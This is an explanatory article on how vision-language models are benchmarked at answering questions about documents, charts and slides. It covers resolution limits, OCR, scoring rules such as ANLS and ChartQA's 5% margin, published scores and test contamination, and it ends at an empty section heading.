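# How reliably vision-language models answer questions about documents, charts and slides

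## What the tests ask and how answers are scored

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. A user can give it a scanned invoice, a bar chart or a forty-page report, ask a question in ordinary language, and get back a number, a name or a paragraph. The best-known VLMs, including OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, are closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, and run it themselves.

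Researchers use benchmarks to measure how well VLMs answer such questions. A benchmark is a fixed collection of pages and questions, with a reference answer for each question. The result is usually a single percentage, which means little on its own because benchmarks differ in how much of a page's detail reaches the model, what the questions require, and how closely an answer must match the reference to earn a point.

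### From page to answer

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the parts of one vision-language model. Software first resizes the page image if it is too large and cuts it into square patches, 16 pixels on a side. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, turns each patch into a list of numbers. A smaller network then merges each two-by-two block of these lists into one visual token, which the language model can process alongside the tokens that stand for pieces of words. The language model uses the visual tokens and the question to write its answer.

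Each visual token therefore covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and the number of tokens is height × width ÷ (16 × 16 × 4). *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark for long texts rendered as images, gives the example of an 896 by 896 image, which becomes 784 tokens. On a page scanned at 130 dots per inch, each square is about a quarter of an inch wide, enough for three or four letters of ordinary body type.

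Small print loses detail when images are resized. The original Qwen-VL resized every image to 448 by 448 pixels, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), and at that size a capital letter in ten-point type on an A4 page is under 4 pixels tall. Later versions let the number of tokens grow with the image, but each company still sets its own limits. Anthropic's developer guide *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch, which measures 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. On the standard tier, an image may use at most 1,568 tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. The page needs 2,145, so the service shrinks it to 924 by 1,307 pixels before the model processes it. The high-resolution tier allows 4,784 tokens and processes the same page without shrinking it. Google caps the tokens per image according to a setting, and its *Media resolution* guide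 recommends 560 tokens for PDFs and 1,120 for other images. OpenAI rejects images above 30,000 patches. Its *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6,000 by 6,000 pixel image, which needs 35,344 patches at full detail and fits only if it is shrunk to 2,500 patches.

*Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) measures how shrinking an image affects the size of text a model can read. It tested seven current models on random five-character codes, printed at ten sizes on plain gray images, and recorded the capital-letter height at which each model read half the codes exactly. On the smallest image, 1,024 pixels wide, every model did this at 6 pixels or less. On an image 8,000 pixels wide, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed letters 12.0 pixels tall, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at a setting equivalent to its default, needed 13.2. Comparing Claude's two resolution settings tested directly whether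 shrinking was the cause. The higher setting keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side on the largest image, and the readable letter height differed between settings by a factor of 1.73 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 for Sonnet 5.5, almost exactly what shrinking alone predicts. On the next smaller image the factor was only about 1.55, so shrinking explains most of the difference there, but perhaps not all of it.

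Capitals in a six-point footnote on Anthropic's example page shrink from roughly 7.6 pixels tall to 6.5. That is still above the sizes at which these models read half the codes correctly, but that accuracy is too low for account numbers, and a coarser scan would eliminate the margin. Resolution can have a large effect on benchmark scores. In *Zoom Where the Answer Looks* (2026), the older open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 56.0 to 91.6 on a test of scanned pages when its pixel limit per image quadrupled.

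Models can also fail on questions about text they can read. In *VLMs Read Aloud*, Shi (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B images containing only the passages needed for each question, in characters 15 pixels tall. The model could transcribe the answer for 84% of the questions. Of those, it answered 66.4% correctly from its own transcript but only 55.7% from the image. Most of the wrong answers were other names or figures from the same passage, so the model had picked the wrong item rather than misread the right one. The gap between transcript and image shrank to 3.8 points when the characters were 24 pixels tall. It was also small or absent in models that reason in writing before they answer, apparently because their reasoning quotes the passage. GPT-6.1 had a gap of 3.6 points and Gemini 4 had none.

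Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *From Perception to Cognition* that most models encode the image once, at the start, and do not go back to it while they work out the answer, so they cannot recover a detail that the encoder missed. Software around the model can work around this by cropping a region of the original image and sending it again at full size, as Vohra and Xu did in part of their study. Two products built on the same model can therefore differ in what they can read.

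### Running OCR first

The older way to answer questions about a document is to convert the text in its image into machine-readable text with optical character recognition (OCR), then give a language model only that text. This takes little computation, and the model doesn't have to process images. But OCR mistakes are permanent, and anything that is not text is lost, including the color of a line, the height of a bar, and often the arrangement of a table.

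*DocVQA* (Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar, 2020) checked how often the right answer appeared anywhere in the output of a commercial OCR program of the time. It did for 87% of the test questions, but this check allowed false matches, such as an answer of "2" matching the "2" in "2020". When the answer's words had to appear as whole words in order, the figure fell to 77%. A system that could only copy from the OCR text would have failed on the rest, however well it understood the question.

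Current models mostly do better when they are sent the image. *Text, Pixels, or Both?* (2026) tested text alone, images alone and both together on four models and two document collections. Text alone was cheaper and faster, but inputs that included images scored higher on both collections. Some of that difference may come from errors in the OCR program, which was not among the best available. *OCR or Not?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that on business documents, powerful models did about as well from the image alone as with OCR text added.

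*Structured Attention Matters to Multimodal LLMs in Document Understanding* (2025) reports that adding plain OCR text to the page images lowered scores on a benchmark of long documents, while adding text that preserved the structure of tables raised them. Shi's results suggest that blurry pages of prose are worth transcribing first, but that pages of charts are better left as images. On pages from long reports at 144 dots per inch, Qwen3-VL-8B answered as well from the image as from its own transcript. At 48 dots per inch, it scored 25.8 points higher from the transcript on questions whose evidence was text. Where the evidence was purely pictorial, transcribing lowered its score by 8.3 points.

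### What the questions ask for

Researchers have built benchmarks around several task families, groups of tasks that ask for the same kind of reading.

DocVQA is the standard test for single-page documents. Mathew and colleagues collected 50,000 questions on 12,767 page images from an archive of industry documents, mostly from 1960 to 2000. The pages include printed, typewritten and handwritten text. One question about a form is "What is the Extension Number as per the voucher?", and the answer is (910) 741-0673. Question writers had to copy each answer word for word from the page, so DocVQA tests finding and reading text, with almost no calculation.

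InfographicVQA applies the same format to infographics, which are posters that mix text, icons and small charts. *ICDAR 2021 Competition on Document VisualQuestion Answering* (2021) treats the two as separate tasks. A typical question might be which of four age groups spends the most on streaming, and answering it requires matching a number to the icon beside it. Some questions also need a little arithmetic.

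The usual test for charts is *ChartQA* (Masry, Do and colleagues, 2022), which has 9,608 questions written by people and 23,111 that a language model generated from chart summaries. Its bar, line and pie charts come from four sources, including Statista and the Pew Research Center. One chart shows opinions about Brazil's economy as two lines, and the question is "Which year has the most divergent opinions about Brazil's economy?" The answer is 2015, which a reader finds by comparing the lines year by year and looking for the widest gap. In a sample of 300 of the human-written questions, about three quarters needed this kind of multi-step reasoning. *ChartQAPro* (Masry, Islam and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor that draws on 99 sources and includes dashboards, infographics and questions that cannot be answered from the chart.

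To answer questions about a slide deck, a model must also find the relevant information. SlideVQA provides a whole deck, and some of its questions are multi-hop, meaning they need evidence from two or more places. For example, to answer "By how much did sales in the region with the most stores exceed the company's target?", a model might need the store counts from one slide and the sales and target from two others. It could read every slide correctly and still give the wrong answer by picking the wrong region.

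MMLongBench-Doc tests models on long documents, which averaged 47 pages in Shi's experiments. The evidence for an answer may be in a paragraph, a table, a chart or a figure. A model might be asked, for example, which of the risks listed in an annual report's opening letter has no entry in the table of provisions sixty pages later. The benchmark also includes questions that the document does not answer.

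In the last family of tests, the model must return the contents of the page rather than one fact. For transcription, it writes out all the visible text, often with the tables in a set format. For field extraction, it follows an instruction such as "Return the invoice number, the date and the total", and the output goes straight into a database. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of task among the 13 in its five-language benchmark, MDU.

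### The scoring rules

The strictest rule is exact match:

score = 1 if the answer is identical to a reference answer, otherwise 0

The benchmark's result is the average score over all questions. Exact-match scoring is easy to interpret but often unfair. If the only reference answer is "23 Sep 1970", a model that writes "September 23, 1970" scores zero on that question.

Most document benchmarks use ANLS instead, short for average normalized Levenshtein similarity. *Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (2019) introduced it for questions about signs and labels in photographs. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer string gives a normalized distance, NL, between 0 and 1. Then:

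score = 1 − NL if NL is below 0.5, otherwise 0

If a question has several reference answers, the best score counts, and ANLS is the average score over all questions. The cut-off is used because an answer with a few wrong characters is probably the right text misread, while one with half its characters wrong is probably the wrong text.

Suppose an invoice shows 1,284 and the model answers 1,234. One of the five characters, counting the comma, is wrong, so the normalized Levenshtein distance (NL) is 0.2 and the answer scores 0.8, although the figure is off by 50. The penalty for one wrong digit shrinks as the number gets longer, so the same mistake in a twelve-digit account number still scores 0.92. Answering 47 for 42 gives an NL of exactly 0.5, which scores 0 under the original rule and 0.5 under the version in *Document Understanding Dataset and Evaluation (DUDE)* (2023).

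ANLS made more sense when it was new. Mathew and colleagues chose it as their main measure because OCR programs are imperfect and they did not want to penalize a question-answering system heavily for small OCR errors. A VLM that works from the image reads the text itself, so a wrong digit is the model's own error, and it is the kind of error that worries someone paying an invoice. *Keep Images in Sight* (2026), which still uses ANLS for DocVQA, notes that a higher score does not necessarily mean more exact answers.

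Chart benchmarks use relaxed accuracy:

score = 1 if |answer − reference| ≤ 0.05 × |reference|, otherwise 0

ChartQA requires an exact match for answers that are not numbers and accepts numbers within 5% of the correct value. Masry and colleagues took this margin from an earlier benchmark, to allow for small errors when software extracts data from a chart. The margin is reasonable for the height of an unlabeled bar, which people also have to estimate. But it also applies to numbers printed on the chart, so a model that reads 1,284 as 1,234 gets full credit, because the two differ by 3.9%.

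The 5% margin works worst for years. If the right answer is 2019, it accepts any year from 1919 to 2119. The rule in the ChartQA paper makes no exception for years, so any year the chart could plausibly show would pass on the question about Brazil's economy. In ChartQAPro, Masry and colleagues fix this by requiring an exact match for years, multiple-choice letters and true-or-false answers. They keep the 5% margin for other numbers and use ANLS for text. The older rule has persisted, though. *Keep Images in Sight*, from November 2026, still describes ChartQA scoring with the 5% margin and an exception only when the reference answer is zero.

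The table applies these rules to four answers.

| Reference | Model's answer | Exact match | ANLS | ChartQA's rule | ChartQAPro's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,284 | 1,234 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| 2019 | 2010 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Female | Females | 0 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 23 Sep 1970 | September 23, 1970 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only answer that every rule scores at zero is the correct one. Formatting problems of this sort have pushed researchers toward the model judge, a language model that decides whether an answer matches the reference:

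score = 1 if the judge finds that answer and reference mean the same, otherwise 0

In *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a revision of the long-report benchmark, the judge gets the question, the reference answer, the expected format and the model's full response, but not the document. It must treat the reference as correct and decide only whether the response agrees with it. The judge therefore can't misread the document, but it repeats any error in the reference.

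Judges of this kind are good but not interchangeable. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) used one to re-examine about 37,000 answers that the official rules of six benchmarks had marked wrong. People then reviewed a sample of 570 and found that the judge's precision was 97.6%, meaning they agreed with nearly all of the answers it accepted. A second judge model, run on the same answers, agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is substantial agreement, but the remaining disagreement is enough to change a close ranking.

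Transcription needs yet another scoring method, because no model reproduces a full page character for character. Gabburo and colleagues score it as 1 − (Levenshtein distance ÷ length of the reference), with a floor of zero. For ordinary questions on the page's running text, they use token recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the response, because their references are full sentences, which exact match would handle badly. Token recall does not penalize a response that contains the right words and then adds a false statement.

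Because scoring rules differ, percentages from different benchmarks cannot safely be compared. Mathew and colleagues had volunteers answer the DocVQA test questions, and the same set of answers scored 0.981 under ANLS and 94.36% under exact match. A model with an ANLS of 0.96 would fall short of the human ANLS but would seem to beat humans if compared with their exact-match score. The scoring rule can also vary within a benchmark. *Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (2025) reports both exact match and ANLS for DocVQA, and both exact match and relaxed accuracy for ChartQA. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* warns that its results are not comparable with those of the original benchmark. The same system scores higher under the new judge, with the largest gains on lists and free text. An average over MDU's 13 tasks combines character distances, word recall and the share of instructions a model followed, so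 it can rank models but cannot be read as a share of correct answers.

### Accuracy and reliability

Even a perfect scoring rule would measure only accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. Anyone who wants a model to process invoices unsupervised also needs it to be reliable. A reliable model gives the right answer every time, even when the page changes in ways that should not matter, and indicates when the page does not contain the answer.

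Two models can have the same accuracy but differ in how consistently they fail. Suppose each answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly. One always fails on the same ten, all of them charts without printed values, so a user can check those charts by hand and trust the model on everything else. The other fails on a different ten each time, so the user has to check every answer. Repeated runs distinguish the two models through the all-correct rate, the chance that several attempts at the same question are all right. Answers can vary between runs even in simple reading. When Vohra and Xu sent a tenth of their test images a second time, unchanged, between 84% and 100% of the second readings gave the same code as the first, depending on the model and setting.

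A model can be perfectly consistent on one image and still fail on a near copy, so small variations need to be tested separately. Lowering the scanning resolution can matter a lot, as Shi's 25.8-point gap at 48 dots per inch shows. Researchers can also make a counterfactual chart by redrawing a chart with different data while keeping its design and the question the same. The model's answer should change to fit the new data, but a model that relies on what it remembers about the subject may not change its answer.

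The usual scores are weakest at measuring how models handle questions without an answer. DocVQA's questions all have answers on the page, so a model loses no points by always guessing. ChartQAPro includes questions such as "What is the total count of hospitalizations on August 31st?" about a chart that does not show that count, and the reference answer is "Unanswerable". *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* reports accuracy alongside a precision figure that falls when a model confidently answers a question that has no answer.

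A separate figure for invented answers is necessary because accuracy alone can hide them. On a test with 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable questions, a model that answers everything and gets all 80 answerable ones right scores 80%. A cautious model that declines the 20 unanswerable questions, but also needlessly declines 20 others, scores the same if the rest of its answers are right. Only the first model has invented answers, one for each of the 20 unanswerable questions.

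## Published scores on the older public tests

DocVQA, InfographicVQA and ChartQA date from 2020 to 2022, and developers still report scores on them when they release a model. Hardly anyone outside the companies checks these scores. LLM Stats, a website that collects published results, lists DocVQA scores for 26 models, all marked as self-reported and none as verified. Developers usually give ANLS on a scale of 0 to 100, so 0.95 appears as 95.

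### From 2021 to 2024

The best system in the 2021 DocVQA competition scored 87.1, 11 points below the human score of 98.1, according to *ICDAR 2021 Competition on Document VisualQuestion Answering*. *Capability-Routed Visual Retrieval and Evidence Threading for Long-Context Document Question Answering* (2026) repeats the original results for the other two tests, InfographicVQA and ChartQA, which were much lower. LayoutLM, an early model for documents, scored 27.2 on InfographicVQA, where people scored 98.0. The best system in the original ChartQA results scored 51.8 overall and 40.1 on human-written questions.

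Vision-language models closed most of the gap quickly. *StrucTexTv3* (2024) reports that Qwen-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model Alibaba released in 2023, scored 65.1 on DocVQA, 35.4 on InfographicVQA and 65.7 on ChartQA. *InternVL3.5* (2025), the report on a rival open-weight family, lists scores of 94.5, 76.5 and 83.0 for Qwen2-VL-7B, its 2024 successor of the same size. Part of the improvement probably came from larger input images, since Qwen-VL shrank every page to a small fixed size. The next two generations at about this size added only 1.2 and 0.4 points on DocVQA. Closed models had reached the same range by 2024, when GPT-4o scored 92.8 on DocVQA and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 95.2.

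### The newest scores

In January 2026, a model that Meta had built to recommend videos had the highest DocVQA score of any single model. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NEXT*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model to pick out text and other details in video frames, and used DocVQA to test this ability. It scored 97.28 on the official leaderboard, compared with 97.25 for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. Only a system of several cooperating agents scored higher. The DocVQA test set has 5,188 questions (*Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report*, 2026), so the gap between the two models is equivalent to less than two questions.

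Small models now score almost as well. LLM Reference, another site that collects results, quotes Liquid AI's figure of 96.7 for the 2-billion-parameter LFM3-VL-2B in November 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives 92.0 on InfographicVQA for its largest model and omits DocVQA and ChartQA from its table of vision results.

Recent scores for closed models are harder to find. In *SynthDocBench*, Verma, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) cite DocVQA scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since replaced by newer versions, but they found no public score for GPT-5.4. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives results on all three tests for closed models from 2025, which Alibaba's researchers tested themselves. The table shows scores for those models with extended reasoning switched on, and for the version of Qwen3-VL that answers directly.

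| Model | DocVQA | InfographicVQA | ChartQA | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 98.1 | 98.0 | – | original papers |
| NEXT-8B | 97.3 | – | – | Liu and colleagues, 2026 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97.1 | 89.2 | 90.3 | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.1 | 83.1 | 89.6 | same |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 93.3 | 72.4 | 79.1 | same |
| LFM3-VL-2B | 96.7 (validation set) | – | – | LLM Reference, 2026 |
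| InternVL3.5-241B | 94.9 | 82.0 | 88.0 | *InternVL3.5*, 2025 |
| Gemma 4 31B | – | 92.0 | – | *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.4 | – | – | Verma and colleagues, 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.0 | – | – | same |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.6 | 84.2 | 83.3 | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 92.5 | 69.4 | 86.2 | same |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 79.0 | 59.7 | same |

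Leading models now score so close to the maximum on DocVQA that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Verma and colleagues cite scores for six models, ranging from 92.0 to 96.5, and all three open-weight models score higher than all three closed ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at 93.7, is slightly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. But on the long reports that they generated for their own test, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72.5% of the questions correctly and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 8.1%. DocVQA rankings are therefore a poor guide to which model is better at reading documents in general.

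Models' scores still vary widely on InfographicVQA. The smallest and largest versions of Qwen3-VL score 16.8 points apart on it, compared with 11.2 on ChartQA and 3.8 on DocVQA.

The comparison with people also depends on what is on the page. In the leaderboard results that Liu and colleagues reproduce, Qwen3-VL beats the human score on both forms and tables, but by no more than about a tenth of a point. It scores 93.4 on figures and diagrams, against 97.6 for people, and 92.6 on photographs and other images, against 97.4. The overall gap is still less than a point because most DocVQA questions are about text.

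### Developers' figures as evidence

GPT-5's 59.7 on ChartQA is the oddest score in the table, and the form of its answers is a more likely cause than an inability to read the charts. The older GPT-4o scores 85.7 in the *InternVL3.5* report. In Alibaba's own results, GPT-5 scores 89.2, about the same as Qwen3-VL, on descriptive questions from CharXiv, another test with more complex charts. ChartQA's scoring rule requires a bare number or word, so a program that applies it literally gives no credit for the right number inside a sentence.

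Other results fit this explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ChartQA score drops from 83.3 to 62.6 when Alibaba limits its reasoning, while its DocVQA score rises slightly. Alibaba's own models are also affected. *InternVL3.5* lists Qwen2.5-VL-32B at 64.9 on ChartQA and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B at 84.0. Outside researchers used text matching to test Qwen3-VL-8B for *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents* (2026), and it scored 81.2 on ChartQA, while Alibaba reports 89.6. The newer Qwen3.5-9B scored 70.7, lower than Qwen2-VL-7B from 2024. On DocVQA, these three models were within a point of one another.

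A developer knows how its own model phrases answers and can write the prompt to suit it, but has less reason to do so for a competitor's model. A low score that one company publishes for another's model is therefore weak evidence that the model is poor at the task. ChartQA scores are especially sensitive to how the prompt is written.

Even copied scores can differ between papers. Verma and colleagues cite 93.7 on DocVQA for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while *InternVL3.5* lists 95.7. The higher figure is probably right, because the lower one would put the model just below the 3-billion-parameter version, which scored 93.9. Scoring methods also vary within LLM Reference's list, which ranks DocVQA entries by ANLS even though the second-place entry used ChatGPT as a judge.

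Image size can matter more than any of this. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives the 31-billion-parameter model a score of 92.0 on InfographicVQA with up to 1,120 visual tokens per image, and 82.8 with up to 280. The 12-billion-parameter model falls from 88.4 to 58.7. Google puts the higher figures in the main table and the lower ones in an appendix, so someone who reads only the main table could run the 12B model at the lower setting without knowing that it scores about 30 points lower there.

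Shrinking an image lowers scores more on some tests than on others, since a chart with a few large labels stays much easier to read than a dense poster. In *Zoom Where the Answer Looks*, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 500 questions from each benchmark with only 196 visual tokens per image. It scored 78.1 on DocVQA and 50.2 on InfographicVQA, both far below Alibaba's figures, but its 83.2 on ChartQA was only about six points below.

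Developers also choose which comparisons to present in launch reports. The text of *InternVL3.5* describes its models as "outperforming other open-source and closed-source models" on document tests, but in its own table the older Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL3-78B both beat the largest InternVL3.5 model on DocVQA, InfographicVQA and ChartQA. Liu and colleagues single out figures, free text and photographs as areas where their model beats Qwen3-VL, but do not mention in the text that it trails on forms, tables and handwriting. In its table of vision results, Google compares Gemma 4 only with its own Gemma 3, and gives the new model a reasoning mode that the old one lacks. Readers can correct these impressions from the numbers in the reports' tables, but the summaries are advertising, and ranking models by them would be a mistake.

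### Training data and answer keys

DocVQA comes with 39,463 training questions about pages from the same archive as the test pages. Training on them is allowed, but it means that the test measures performance on familiar kinds of pages and questions. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes training on the official training questions for all three tests with special tags in the prompt, then measuring the scores with the same tags, which an ordinary user uploading an invoice will not add.

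Liu and colleagues show roughly how much tuning of this kind can raise a score. They raised Qwen3-VL-8B's DocVQA score from 96.10 to 97.28 without changing the model's size or design. The largest gain, 0.48 points, came from adding more real and synthetic document questions. Another 0.23 came from a step aimed partly at the scoring rule. When a training question had several acceptable answers, they trained the model on the one closest to what it already wrote, using the same character distance as ANLS. Some of the gain surely reflects better reading, since one stage rewarded the model for noticing details. But 1.2 points is more than the gap between first and fourth place on that leaderboard, so a one-point lead could come entirely from this kind of tuning.

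Leaked test material is a more serious problem, because a model may remember the answer. *FineVision* (2025) found that between 2.15% and 3.05% of the images in three widely used training collections also appeared in common benchmarks, compared with 1.02% in its own collection. Removing the shared images and retraining lowered average scores by 2.7 to 3.7 points for the three older collections and by 1.6 for FineVision. These are averages over many benchmarks, and the removed images may also have taught the models useful skills, so the drop is not a direct measure of memorization. It is still large enough to matter on tests where the leading models are a point apart.

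The danger may be smaller for DocVQA. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a filter that flagged 0.19% of a training collection for overlap with any of 62 benchmarks and 0.008% for overlap with DocVQA. The official DocVQA leaderboard also scores answers on a held-out test set. LFM3-VL-2B's 96.7 comes from the validation set, which offers less protection because its answers are public. Google says it filtered benchmark material out of Gemma 4's training data but does not say how much it found.

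Errors in the reference answers, by contrast, lower scores. If 3% of the references are wrong, a model that reads every page perfectly will score about 97, or a little more if some wrong references resemble the right answer. It can score higher only by reproducing the mistakes. For DocVQA, the best results suggest that the problem is small. NEXT-8B lost 2.7 points in total, so faulty references can account for no more than that. Human volunteers lost 1.9 points, which must also include their own slips and harmless differences in wording. A model scoring 97 may therefore have very little left to gain, and some of its remaining "errors" may be correct answers.

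On ChartQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.8 in 2024, and Qwen3-VL scored 90.3 more than a year later. The last tenth of the questions may be difficult, the reference answers may be wrong, or the scoring rule may be too strict about wording. Distinguishing these explanations would require checking a random sample of questions against the charts. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, a careful revision of a related test, did not check a random sample. It took its corrections from questions that one system had answered confidently and scored zero on, which is an efficient way to find errors but does not measure the overall error rate. In about 95 further cases, a capable system disagreed with the reference answer and the reviewers could not prove which was right.

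### What a score of 95 means

A DocVQA score is an average that includes partial credit, so a score of 95 does not mean that 95 answers in 100 were right. In the study by Mathew and colleagues, human volunteers lost 1.9 points under ANLS, while 5.6% of their answers failed an exact match, so each inexact answer lost about a third of its credit on average. If a model's inexact answers were equally close to the reference answers, a score of 95 would mean that roughly 15 answers in 100 differed from the reference. If every inexact answer scored zero, only 5 in 100 would differ, and in either case some of the differences would be harmless.

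A model with this score should find a printed fact on a legible single page, of the kind found in an office archive, about nine times in ten or better, if it receives the page at about the size the developer used. This rate applies to each question. If a model reads each field of an invoice correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all ten fields right on only about 60% of invoices.

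A DocVQA score does not show which answers are wrong. It also does not show how a model handles questions that the page does not answer, because DocVQA has none. The score does not hold for harder material either. Even on single charts, Verma and colleagues note that scores fall by more than 30 points from ChartQA to ChartQAPro.

A difference of one or two points on DocVQA is too small to help choose between models. A difference of ten points on InfographicVQA deserves attention if the same people ran both models at the same image size. Otherwise, a user would learn more by trying both models on fifty of their own pages.

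## Harder chart tests with human scores for comparison

ChartQA's charts mostly have their values printed on the bars, lines or slices, so a model can answer many of the questions by reading text. In *ChartMuseum*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how many by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet write out all the text printed on each chart before it received the question, and then answer from that text alone. It scored 74.1% on ChartQA this way, compared with 87.4% from the image. On ChartMuseum, their own benchmark, it scored 15.2% from the text and 61.3% from the image.

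Researchers built three harder benchmarks, ChartMuseum, CharXiv and ChartQAPro, as ChartQA scores approached 90%. CharXiv takes its charts from scientific papers, and ChartQAPro covers a wide range of websites and question types. Each benchmark has a human score, which helps show whether a model scored low because it is weak or because the questions are unreasonable.

### How the three tests differ

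For CharXiv, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) collected 2,323 charts from preprints in eight academic subjects. Graduate students looked at ten figures at a time and picked one chart that looked unlike those they already had. Each chart has four descriptive questions and one reasoning question. The descriptive questions follow 19 templates and cover basics such as titles, axis labels and the number of labeled ticks. One of the four can't be answered from the chart. The reasoning question is specific to the chart and may require a comparison, an estimate or a calculation, but it doesn't require knowledge of the subject.

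ChartQAPro has 1,948 questions about 1,341 charts, a third of which are dashboards and infographics. The questions include multiple choice, claims to judge true or false, follow-up questions in a conversation, and hypotheticals, such as what a share would be if it fell by ten points. Masry and colleagues wrote the first questions themselves, had GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude generate more, and threw out the easy ones. Even experts find it hard to write unambiguous questions about complicated charts. When a second person checked these questions, the two annotators agreed on only 66.17% of them at first, and they revised the rest until they agreed.

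Thirteen computer scientists wrote ChartMuseum's 1,162 questions, about 928 images, without help from a language model. Each question took about 20 minutes, including review, and had to have at least four possible answers, with only one correct. For charts without printed values, they wrote questions that compare values instead of asking for estimates, so the scoring doesn't need to allow a 5% margin of error.

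They also sorted the questions by the kind of reasoning required. Reading "37%" off a labeled pie slice counts as text reasoning, while noticing that two variables rise together in a scatterplot counts as visual reasoning. Of the 1,000 test questions, 510 are mainly visual and 123 can be answered almost entirely from text. The rest require both kinds of reasoning or can be answered with either.

The table gives the first published results, which are now history.

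| Benchmark | Questions | Human score | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv, descriptive (2024) | 9,292 | 92.1 | GPT-4o, 84.5 | InternVL Chat V1.5, 58.5 |
| CharXiv, reasoning (2024) | 2,323 | 80.5 | GPT-4o, 47.1 | InternVL Chat V1.5, 29.2 |
| ChartQAPro (2025) | 1,948 | 85.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 55.8 | Qwen2-VL-7B, 37.2 |
| ChartMuseum (2025) | 1,162 | 93.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 63.0 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 38.5 |

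Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored almost 35 points lower on ChartQAPro than on ChartQA, where it had scored 90.5. Open-weight models had seemed to match closed ones on ChartQA but scored far below them on all three new tests. Wang and colleagues suspected that the open-weight models had trained on questions too similar to the test questions. To test this, they took 174 questions from older benchmarks and wrote new ones about the same charts. SPHINX V2, an open-weight model, scored 63.2% on the original questions and 28.7% on the new ones, while the closed models' scores barely changed.

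### What the human scores mean

People got almost one in five of CharXiv's reasoning questions wrong, a high error rate for questions that need no special knowledge. Wang and colleagues suspect that the participants or the automatic grader made mistakes. A model that scores 82% has matched the people in that study, but a careful reader with plenty of time might beat both.

ChartQAPro's human score of 85.0 is slightly too high to compare directly with the models' scores. It is the average of the scores for the five question types, while the models' scores are averages over all questions. The human score would be about 84 if it were also averaged over all questions. People scored 94.0 on multiple-choice questions but only 70.4 on hypothetical ones, some of which call for estimates on which reasonable people could differ.

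ChartMuseum's human score of 93.0 comes from a sample of 100 questions. Three annotators answered each one, and the majority answer counted. The annotators had all written questions for other parts of the benchmark, so one ordinary reader would probably score lower. They missed only one of the 57 visual questions in the sample but six of the other 43, whereas the models did worst on the visual questions.

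### Newer models

The gap has narrowed since these first results, at least on the easier questions. In Alibaba's 2025 tests, GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL both scored about 89 on CharXiv's descriptive questions, roughly three points below people. Newer CharXiv scores may be too high, because the answers for 1,000 of its charts are public and a model may have trained on them. *Section 6*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, lists CharXiv's reasoning questions among three benchmarks that Anthropic examined closely for this problem.

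*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight more recent models in November 2026, none of them from the Claude or Gemini families. The benchmark covers many kinds of images and has separate categories for reading charts and tracing lines. The scores below are the share of questions a model got right in at least one of three tries.

| Model | Chart recognition | Line tracing |
|---|---|---|
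| GPT-6 Astra | 78.7 | 84.0 |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 67.4 | 80.0 |
| Seed-Evolving | 66.1 | 68.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 56.4 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8 | 28.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.4 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 27.2 | 32.0 |
| GLM-4.6V | 20.6 | 44.0 |

These figures are not comparable with scores on the other three tests. Counting the best of three tries raises them, but Su and colleagues also removed questions that models already answered easily, which lowers them. Each question entered the benchmark only after three people, working separately, had answered it correctly. GPT-6 Astra failed all three tries on about a fifth of these chart questions, even though people can answer them. The model's error rate on everyday charts should be lower, because the benchmark questions were chosen to be hard for models.

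GPT-6 Astra scored much higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and both models received the images at their original size. Qwen-3.8-Max received resized images, so its place in the ranking is less certain. The line-tracing scores are also rough because they are all multiples of 4%, which suggests the test had only about 25 questions.

### Accuracy by what the question needs

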